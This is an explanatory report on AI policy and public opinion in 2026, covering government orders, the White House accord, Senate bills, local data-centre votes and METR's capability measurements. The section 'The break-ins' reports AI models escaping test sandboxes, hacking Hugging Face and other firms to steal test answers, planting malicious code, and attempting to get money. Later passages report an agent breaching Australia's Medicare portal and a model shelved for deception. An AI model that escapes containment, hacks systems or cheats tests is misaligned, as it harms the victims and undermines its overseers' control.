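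Congressional leaders tried to put a similar clause in the annual defence bill that autumn and gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 stayed in force. Most of the binding duties on American developers came from states, and the order was an attempt to remove them.

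Companies and investors were also spending heavily on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to back candidates who prefer light national rules to state ones. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. All this money was committed before the surge, when AI was still a minor issue for most voters.

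### The forced withdrawal in June

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A broader executive order followed at the start of June. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the order came the day before OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan came out the same week. Federal officials and lawmakers were therefore already looking for a federal approach three months before Coxon resigned.

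The order set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), an unsigned blog post, says that the National Security Agency would also develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, the Treasury would set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and prosecutors would prioritize AI-enabled cybercrime. It also says that the White House had cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May after David Sacks intervened. The post is a weak source for private events, but its account is consistent with an administration divided over whether to have any review at all.

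The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

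The withdrawal was a binding duty, since Anthropic couldn't refuse it. It also makes the access scheme harder to classify as voluntary, because after 12 June every developer knew that the government could take a product off the market. It is unclear whether the government would do so to a company that only declined a review, partly because it kept the rules private. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House on 4 August and left with a new voluntary framework. Smaller laboratories complained that they couldn't see it. Nolan (2026) reported on this in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, a month before the surge.

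The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model is a more likely cause of all this than public demand. Officials could learn about that ability from the company and from their own experts, whereas few voters ranked AI among their top issues in The Argument's survey, taken in the week of the order. The Commerce Department also didn't need a new law. Like the attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, it had legal power that it could use whether or not the public was paying attention.

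### The break-ins

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with their guardrails removed, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. On one test the models looked for an existing solution instead of working one out. They escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. They were outside the sandbox for several days before OpenAI noticed, and they hacked other companies as well.

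Anthropic then searched its own records and found that several Claude models had done something similar as early as April, entering the systems of three organisations from environments that were supposed to be sealed. In one case a model planted malicious code in a software repository and made an unauthorised attempt to get at money.

The break-ins were closer to a focusing event than anything previously linked to long-run AI risk, because they had a specific victim and date and the behaviour was plainly unintended. The damage seems to have been limited, and a model that breaks in somewhere to cheat on a test is still a long way from one that takes over the world. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot".

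Proposals for federal action multiplied over the same weeks. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatories, came out the same month. None of these imposed anything on a company, and the break-ins can't have been the only cause, since Obernolte and Trahan had already circulated a draft in June. Most of the ideas that Congress argued about in September had been proposed by the end of July.

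The break-ins also led a nonprofit and a law firm to file a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They argue that OpenAI's models breached California's computer fraud law and that the company cannot defend itself by saying the models acted on their own. No judge has ruled yet, but OpenAI has to respond to the suit in court, whereas it can decline to answer reporters.

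### The chief executives call for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to agree, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). None of them had paused in response to the 2023 open letter.

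Amodei's reasoning was that work on preventing harm could no longer keep up with the models. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, as Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported. His proposals differed a good deal in how much they would cost anyone, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets them out roughly in order of difficulty:

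- Each laboratory would give outside evaluators the access that an employee has, with offices, badges and company laptops.
- The leading laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
- Rival powers, including China, would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
- The same powers would test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
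- They would also set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

Amodei said Anthropic would give the evaluators access immediately, whatever others did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. Both promises were voluntary and specific enough for a reporter to check in six months by asking whether the evaluators have access. The rest of what they proposed depended on other people. Neither man promised to train fewer models by a given date, so the headline "AI chiefs agree to slow down" would have overstated their commitments.

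Coxon's post may have influenced which week Amodei published, but it probably wasn't the source of his argument. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and the Center for AI Safety had already noted in its account of the July letter that AI leaders were showing openness to a collective slowdown. A plan for arms-control talks with China would also be hard to draft in four days, though staff could have helped. At most, the timing suggests that a position Amodei was moving towards became much easier to announce, or harder to keep quiet about, after one of his researchers resigned publicly and drew a hundred million views.

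The calls got attention despite competing with other major news, including a House resolution passed that week rebuking Trump over the war on Iran. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

### The model OpenAI held back

Sixteen days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, an OpenAI safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

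Altman gave a second reason on television the next day. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had to make confident safety claims "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". Executives rarely say so openly that public feeling affects a release. But a model that strays beyond its authorised tasks is also a commercial problem, and OpenAI had spent the summer apologising for one that did, so his remark doesn't show that OpenAI would have released its model in October if the public had been calmer.

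OpenAI chose to delay its own product and could reverse that decision. Nobody outside the company had ordered the delay, so it doesn't fit any of the three levels of scrutiny. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. But for a few weeks, a leading developer had done roughly what a pause commitment requires, seven months after Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause.

The news also broke the day before Brockman was due at the White House, which may be coincidence. On the day of the meeting, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of model testing months before the Hugging Face attack and that executives had pressed for faster testing. If OpenAI expected that article, it had some reason to want a story about its caution published first, but no one has produced evidence that it planned the timing.

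### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump had lunch with the heads of the largest AI companies and then took reporters' questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour, with the executives lined up behind him. That evening he published a document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He had signed it, along with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes four practices that it asks of developers:

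1. Build "robust internal controls" that track what a model can do in sensitive fields such as biology, check its alignment, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. Put a dedicated team in charge of those controls.
3. Appoint an independent external auditor to test whether the controls work.
4. Set up an independent committee of the board to read the auditor's reports and see that the company fixes what they find.

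The companies would also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord also raises the possibility of eventually writing these practices into law.

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball pointed out that when Trump listed the agencies that could act if something went wrong, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so it is the agency best placed to act if a company breaks a public promise.

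The accord is voluntary, and it is weaker than it looks because several signatories were already doing some of what they promised. The external audit is the most valuable part. If auditors get real access and publish what they find, reporters will have a regular source of news that doesn't come from the company's press office. But the published descriptions don't mention any test result that would oblige a company to hold back a model. OpenAI had agreed to more than this a year earlier in its binding memorandum with California.

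Critics objected to the lack of enforcement. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan, however, thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

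Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. He also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Unlike the accord, the order had legal force. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

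### One senator's objection

While the executives were at the White House, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made much of this compulsory. He sought unanimous consent, a procedure for passing uncontroversial business without a vote, which any one senator can block. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz objected, which ended the attempt. His objection doesn't show whether most senators supported the bill. Warner almost certainly didn't expect to win, but he got the contrast with the White House lunch into the day's coverage.

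His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Its terms show how far the accord fell short:

| | June order | September accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Up to 30 days, voluntary | None described | At least 45 days, compulsory |
| Who checks safety | Government testers | Auditor chosen by the company | Safety board |
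| Reporting of incidents | None described | None described | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is at imminent risk |
| Standards | None described | Written by the companies | Set and enforced by the board |

Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges", and he wanted any federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws. This repeated the dispute of 2025. Cruz was offering national safety rules that might also cancel some of the states' rules, and many Democrats think only the states' rules work.

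Cruz had been negotiating his own bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported renewed disagreements three days after Coxon's post, so the talks were under way before the post could have had much effect. They had stalled by the morning of 29 September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that no committee would act before the election. In the meantime, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had pressed for a vote on their own bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement. On the day Cruz objected, Hawley published an article calling for compulsory testing before release.

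The surge made more senators want to be seen doing something, but it didn't change the underlying disagreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had stood beside Trump on the driveway, didn't commit to any legislation. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, thought the Senate should return to the subject after the election unless a catastrophe forced it to do so sooner.

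### China and the midterms

In the week before the accord, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI. The two governments had reportedly been planning September talks on AI since the summer, so the alarm may not have prompted the agreement. The agreement places no requirements on developers. Within days, Trump was lukewarm about it, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

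The midterm elections on 3 November probably had more influence on events. They gave Trump a reason to stage something reassuring five weeks before the vote. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September had found that 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. But the elections also gave senators a reason to put off any bill that might fail.

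For candidates, AI was largely an issue about data centres. A reporter asked Trump whether Republicans could lose seats because of his support for data centres. He replied that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities" and that data centres would become very popular. Voters in dozens of places also had local measures on data centres on their ballots. Nobody had to choose between candidates on extinction risk alone, and people also vote for a party because of prices, the war and other issues. The results therefore can't show how much the September alarm mattered, even to people who remembered it when they voted.

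### Attention or incidents?

The break-ins are the obvious alternative explanation for what happened in September. Listing the federal measures and companies' promises in chronological order helps separate the two explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Level of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| May | Three companies agree to early testing | Voluntary promise |
| Early June | Executive order on access before release | Voluntary promise |
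| 12 June | Commerce forces Anthropic to withdraw two models | Binding duty |
| **16 July** | **Hugging Face reveals the attack** | |
| July | Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act introduced | Binding only if passed |
| 4 August | Framework for reviewing models, kept private | Voluntary promise, with the June withdrawal as a precedent |
| **8 September** | **Coxon resigns** | |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise access for evaluators | Voluntary promise |
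| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary promise |
| 29 September | Warner's bill, blocked | Binding only if passed |

Between mid-July and early September, the break-ins were public but had not yet drawn a mass audience. Bills and a private framework appeared during that period. Chief executives did not issue their joint call until four days after Coxon's post, and the ceremony took place three weeks after the post. This timing suggests that the surge in attention affected what powerful people were willing to say in public, and how quickly.

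The content of the measures suggests that they were a response to the break-ins. The accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Warner's deadlines for reporting incidents would make little sense as a response to Coxon, who had reported none. Reuters also attributed the pressure on the administration to the rogue agents and to data centres. The two causes most plausibly explain different parts of the response, but new incidents kept coming to light in September, so the periods aren't cleanly separate.

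Three weeks is also too short a time to fairly expect a statute, since Biden's executive order came five months after the extinction statement of 2023. A law in 2027 would weaken the case that the surge produced only promises. But the short time doesn't explain Trump's choice on 29 September. His administration had shown in June that it could force a company to withdraw a model, yet when public attention was much greater, it asked six companies to make promises about their conduct. Officials seem to use their strongest powers when they are worried themselves, and public worry alone gave them a reason to look active.

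### The Medicare breach and the timing of disclosure

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, so Australians could not ask about the breach in July, when the Hugging Face attack was in the news, or in August, when American officials were settling their framework with the companies.

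After the news broke, Australia's prime minister said that the direct effects had been minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was working on new rules for AI, as Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The proposed rules don't bind anyone yet. But within about two months, a minor breach at an Australian public body had moved the government there further towards binding duties than a hundred million views had moved the US government.

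The delay probably added to the anger. A prime minister can treat a small breach as a technical matter if he hears about it promptly, but if he hears months later, he also has to explain why nobody told him. The delay also meant that the news came out after people had spent September hearing that AI companies were gambling with their lives. The breach might have received only brief coverage in the technology pages if it had been announced in June, before the Hugging Face attack.

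OpenAI gained little from the delay, then, and may not have planned it. The company could have discovered the breach long after it happened, as Anthropic did with its own cases. Either way, outsiders learned of an incident soon after it happened only when the victim noticed it:

| Incident | When it happened | When it came out | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | About the end of July | Anthropic, after a search of its records |
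| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | June | September | Apparently OpenAI |
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | By mid-July | 16 July | Hugging Face |

The table leaves out many cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June. A reader following the news would have thought that AI agents became dangerous in the autumn. Comparisons of public concern before and after September have the same problem, because some of the incidents that became public after September had happened earlier.

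A company that controls disclosure can publish several cases at once, so that each gets less attention, or wait for a busy news week. It can also publish early and get credit for candour. There's no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic timed these disclosures to avoid notice, and Anthropic went looking for its cases when it could have kept quiet. But unless outsiders know when a company found out, they can't tell whether it disclosed in good faith or chose the timing to suit itself.

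A reporting deadline would help with this. SB 53 has one, but its definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it probably wouldn't cover the Medicare breach. Warner's bill would have given OpenAI 30 days to report, so the safety board would have learned by the end of July of a breach OpenAI noticed in June. But the board would have been American, so Australia would still have had to wait for someone to pass on the report.

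## Local votes on data centres

American voters imposed binding restrictions on AI companies' buildings in 2026, but not on their models. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Unlike extinction risk, a data centre has a known location and construction date, and neighbours expect its power demand to raise their electricity bills. It also usually needs permission from a local authority, which can refuse.

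### How opinion turned

Lichtenberg dates the turn in public opinion to February and March 2026, citing Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup. Heatmap, an energy news outlet, has the clearest evidence because it asked the same question twice. It told registered voters that data centres house the servers behind "the internet, apps, and artificial intelligence" and asked whether they would support or oppose one near where they lived. Support fell from 44 per cent in autumn 2025 to 28 per cent by February, while opposition rose from 42 to 52 per cent.

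Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53 per cent who opposed a nuclear power plant. Gallup first asked the question in March 2026, so its result can't show a change in opinion. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that opposition to local data centres among voters rose from 26 per cent in March 2025 to 52 per cent in December and 65 per cent in April 2026. Opinion probably shifted over about a year, and the month in which opponents became a majority varies by pollster.

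Poll results also depend on how the question is asked. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* reports that a Politico poll in late January still found more support than opposition. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) gave people the option of neither supporting nor opposing a local data centre, and about a quarter chose it in the summer. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) told voters that data centres power the internet they use for remote work, education and streaming, and more were in favour than against.

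| Poll | Date | What it asked about | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Autumn 2025 | Near where you live | 44% | 42% |
| Change Research | December 2025 | In the local area | 36% | 52% |
| Politico | Late January 2026 | In the local area | 37% | 28% |
| Heatmap | February 2026 | Near where you live | 28% | 52% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | In the area, with a neutral option | 21% | 49% |
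| Gallup | March 2026 | In the area, to support AI | 27% | 71% |
| Napolitan | May 2026 | In the community, for the internet | 49% | 40% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | In the area, with a neutral option | 14% | 61% |

The word "AI" doesn't seem to explain the gap between Gallup's and Napolitan's results. Change Research asked its April question with and without mentioning AI, and local opposition was about 65 per cent both times. Napolitan's list of popular uses probably made more difference. Every pollster who repeated a question found opposition rising, whatever the wording, and TechRadar (2026) reported that Heatmap's figure was 75 per cent by mid-August.

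### Local news and residents' groups

In early 2025, most voters had heard little or nothing about data centres in their communities, according to Change Research. Then large projects by Meta, Google, Amazon and others became visible, and councils held hearings on them. Each hearing, permit and vote gave local reporters something new to report, so one project could stay in the news for months.

Local news also reaches people who do not see viral posts on X. In Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,012 likely voters, 46 per cent said they followed current affairs through local television news, a larger share than for any other source. Only 28 per cent had used X in the past week. The effect of coverage is still hard to separate from the effect of construction, because people can see a building site for themselves.

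Citizens rather than officials proposed more than half of the November ballot measures on data centres, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer proposed an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus on the site of a former General Motors plant. A group called No Janesville Data Center responded with an initiative that would require a public vote on any project there worth more than $450 million (Ballotpedia, 2026).

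On 18 July, a conservative group called Humans First coordinated 142 protests in 42 states, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The group accuses AI companies of concentrating power in their own hands. It asked for each community to be able to decide, rather than for a national or state ban.

### Blocked projects, state pauses and ballots

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a count by Data Center Watch that Lichtenberg cites. That total includes delays, so it overstates what opponents have stopped for good. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, counted only cancellations and found at least 88 since 2021. They also found that more than 50 counties had banned data centres, nearly always temporarily.

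Two governors who had welcomed the industry, Republican Greg Abbott of Texas and Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict data centres over the summer. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for them. New York's governor ordered a one-year moratorium on large new data centres.

Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on data centres, but the governor vetoed it because it would have stopped a project that the town of Jay had already approved for a closed mill. After the veto, communities elsewhere turned to ballot measures, according to the government-affairs firm MultiState. In March, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* listed only five for the whole year.

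CNBC counted 41 measures on November ballots in ten states, while Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states. Ohio had 21 of the measures. A residents' movement called Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten of the state's cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with more than 70 per cent of the vote. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects in general, so the result is weak evidence of support for AI.

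### Piqua, Ohio

Piqua has about 20,000 people, and Meta plans to build a $1 billion data centre there that could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, equate 100 megawatts with the electricity use of 90,000 homes. At full capacity, Meta's site would therefore use as much as:

1,400 ÷ 100 × 90,000 = 1,260,000 homes

That is 63 homes' worth of electricity for every resident.

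Piqua's mayor and two other city commissioners backed the data centre project. Opponents tried to remove all three from office and to write a ban on data centres into the city charter. The city held a special election on the same day as the midterms, and residents had to take an extra step to vote in it. The local public radio station WYSO explained this eight days before the election in Mobley's *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute* (2026).

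Despite the extra step, voters overwhelmingly recalled all three commissioners and approved the ban, WYSO reported just after midnight in Ali's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026). By the following evening, a local television station had reported on what would change in the city. Meta might still go to court, as developers and landowners have done elsewhere, but any commissioner who now wants to help the company will know that voters recalled the last three who did.

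### Why these refusals were binding

The same amount of public anger can do far more to stop a data centre than to pass an AI safety law. A developer usually needs several approvals, such as rezoning, an environmental permit and a grid connection, and opponents only have to block one. Supporters of a federal safety law need both houses of Congress and the president, and in September a single senator's objection stopped Mark Warner's bill.

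Clark and colleagues provide some evidence that local bans depend as much on counties' legal powers as on public opinion. They found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but 12 Michigan counties had banned data centres and only one Texas county had. A likely reason is that Texas counties have very little control over land use.

Ballot measures also let people vote on data centres separately from issues they care about more. In an election for Congress, someone who cares about data centres may still choose a candidate based on prices. In Puck's June survey, only 1 per cent of likely voters named AI as the country's biggest issue. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the two figures aren't comparable because NBC named the issue in its question.

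The costs of data centres were also easy to understand, and in earlier message tests people had responded more to harms close to their own lives than to extinction. On 24 February, the day Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, President Trump promised in his State of the Union address to make technology companies pay for the new power plants their data centres need. His promise addressed household bills, whereas Anthropic's decision had not caused households any loss.

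Ruddock reports that groups linked to Leading the Future, the industry-backed political fund, spent millions of dollars on the midterms but did little to change the results. Culpepper's account would predict this, since business loses much of its advantage once voters pay attention.

### Is AI incidental?

People often object to large projects near their homes, so the votes may have little to do with AI. A November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, reported in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), supports this view. It covered four kinds of project, with answers scored from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support. Data centres scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57. The expected effect on the community's quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, including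 electricity prices.

But that survey came before much of the rise in opposition, and by the following June data centres looked less ordinary. Puck asked the same voters about several projects in their community:

| Project | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon distribution centre | 68% | 24% |
| Traditional factory | 67% | 24% |
| Data centre for searches, streaming and similar services | 35% | 53% |
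| Nuclear power plant | 34% | 57% |
| Data centre for AI | 27% | 62% |

Most of these voters would accept a car or steel factory, so they weren't against large buildings as such. Opposition to the data centre rose by nine points, from 53 per cent, when its purpose was AI. Some of the 53 per cent may have assumed that any new data centre is for AI, which would make nine points an underestimate of the effect of an AI purpose.

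Researchers at the University of Virginia think AI plays a larger part in how people view data centres. They ran a randomised experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. In the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), they conclude that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but judge a data centre by what they think of the whole AI industry.

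Local effects account for most of the opposition to data centres, though concern about AI probably adds to it. Annenberg found that people who used AI often were much less likely than non-users to expect it to harm the country (29 per cent compared with 54), yet they were almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60 per cent compared with 64). If people opposed data centres mainly because of their views on AI, the second gap should be much wider. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and far fewer mentioned concerns about AI itself.

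### Less computing, or computing somewhere else?

When a town refuses a data centre, the developer can try another town. Clark and Halsey argued in February that local opposition was a minor concern for the biggest operators, which prefer to expand existing sites and are delayed more by waits for grid connections. They thought smaller companies looking for new sites would suffer most. Developers can also go abroad. The survey reported in Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) found strong support for new data centres in India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam.

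State restrictions are a more serious obstacle. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc. In February, Clark and Halsey could cite Texas as a state with no cancellations. Since then, Abbott has halted permits and lost his seat to Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned for a moratorium until Texas has new rules on property rights, air, water and power. Lawmakers could pass such rules in a session ending around mid-2027.

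The Nexus Hubbard site in Texas is planned for 6,400 megawatts, mostly for Anthropic. That is eight times the size of the Janesville project, so a state decision affecting Nexus Hubbard could matter more than most of the November measures combined. It isn't clear how far a moratorium would apply to sites already under construction.

Even a strict limit on construction would be a crude way to make AI safer. It could slow every company's plans and give safety researchers more time, but it would apply equally to careful and careless developers. A council that rejects a new data centre also cannot control which models a company trains in its existing ones.

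### Did the backlash prepare people for the warnings?

Between its spring and summer surveys, Annenberg found that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, but it found no sign that people had become gloomier about AI. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change within the margin of error, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two-thirds. Lichtenberg argues that hostility to data centres helped Jacob Coxon's warning reach a hundred million views, but if so, people who turned against data centres should also have become gloomier about AI.

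This is evidence that hostility to data centres hasn't generally spread to AI, but it isn't conclusive. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, and it finished interviewing seven weeks before Coxon resigned. People can also become more willing to listen to a warning without changing their answers to a pollster.

The connection is easier to see among politicians. Bernie Sanders has championed temporary bans on new data centres and a ban on superintelligence. Josh Hawley has proposed making data centres supply their own power and wants compulsory testing of AI models. Abdul El-Sayed made data centres and the cost of living central to his Senate campaign in Michigan, and won. The morning after Coxon's post, he called the AI companies' incentives a defining political question. His voters may have been thinking mostly about their electricity bills, but he will also vote on AI safety laws.

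## Anthropic's research speed-up and share sale, November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy because it expected AI to double the pace of its progress. Few news outlets seem to have reported this. Nine days later its shares began trading, after investors bought more than $81 billion of them in the largest initial public offering ever. A gradual speed-up in research has no victim and no obvious starting date, so this is a good case for studying how a trend becomes news.

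### Putting a date on a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. The paper came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is how long people take on the tasks that it completes 50% of the time. A model that finishes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half the two-hour tasks and hardly any of the two-day tasks has a time horizon of two hours.

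Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that the model works for that long, or that anyone could rely on it for a job of that length. AXRP's podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) set out to explain what the figure means.

On 20 November 2026 METR reported, in an update on the abilities that matter most for AI research, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year this gives:

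12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.33 doublings

2^3.33 ≈ 10

The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. Another year of tenfold growth would take them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have grown by a factor of only about 3.3 in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an earlier update, had already put growth at ten times a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

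Tenfold growth in a year is only about 0.6 per cent a day, so no single day's growth deserves a headline, and exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate the total. METR's graph gives reporters a reason to write about the growth each time a new model adds a point. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a general news story from February, described a tech world that seemed to be "hanging on the latest update to one graph".

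The METR graph can also mislead people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people who share it often imply that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce, which is a broad conclusion to draw from software tasks. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

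The time horizon measures what models can do, not whether AI is speeding up the research that produces them. Outsiders can't assess that speed-up without a company's internal data. Anthropic invited METR to examine it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

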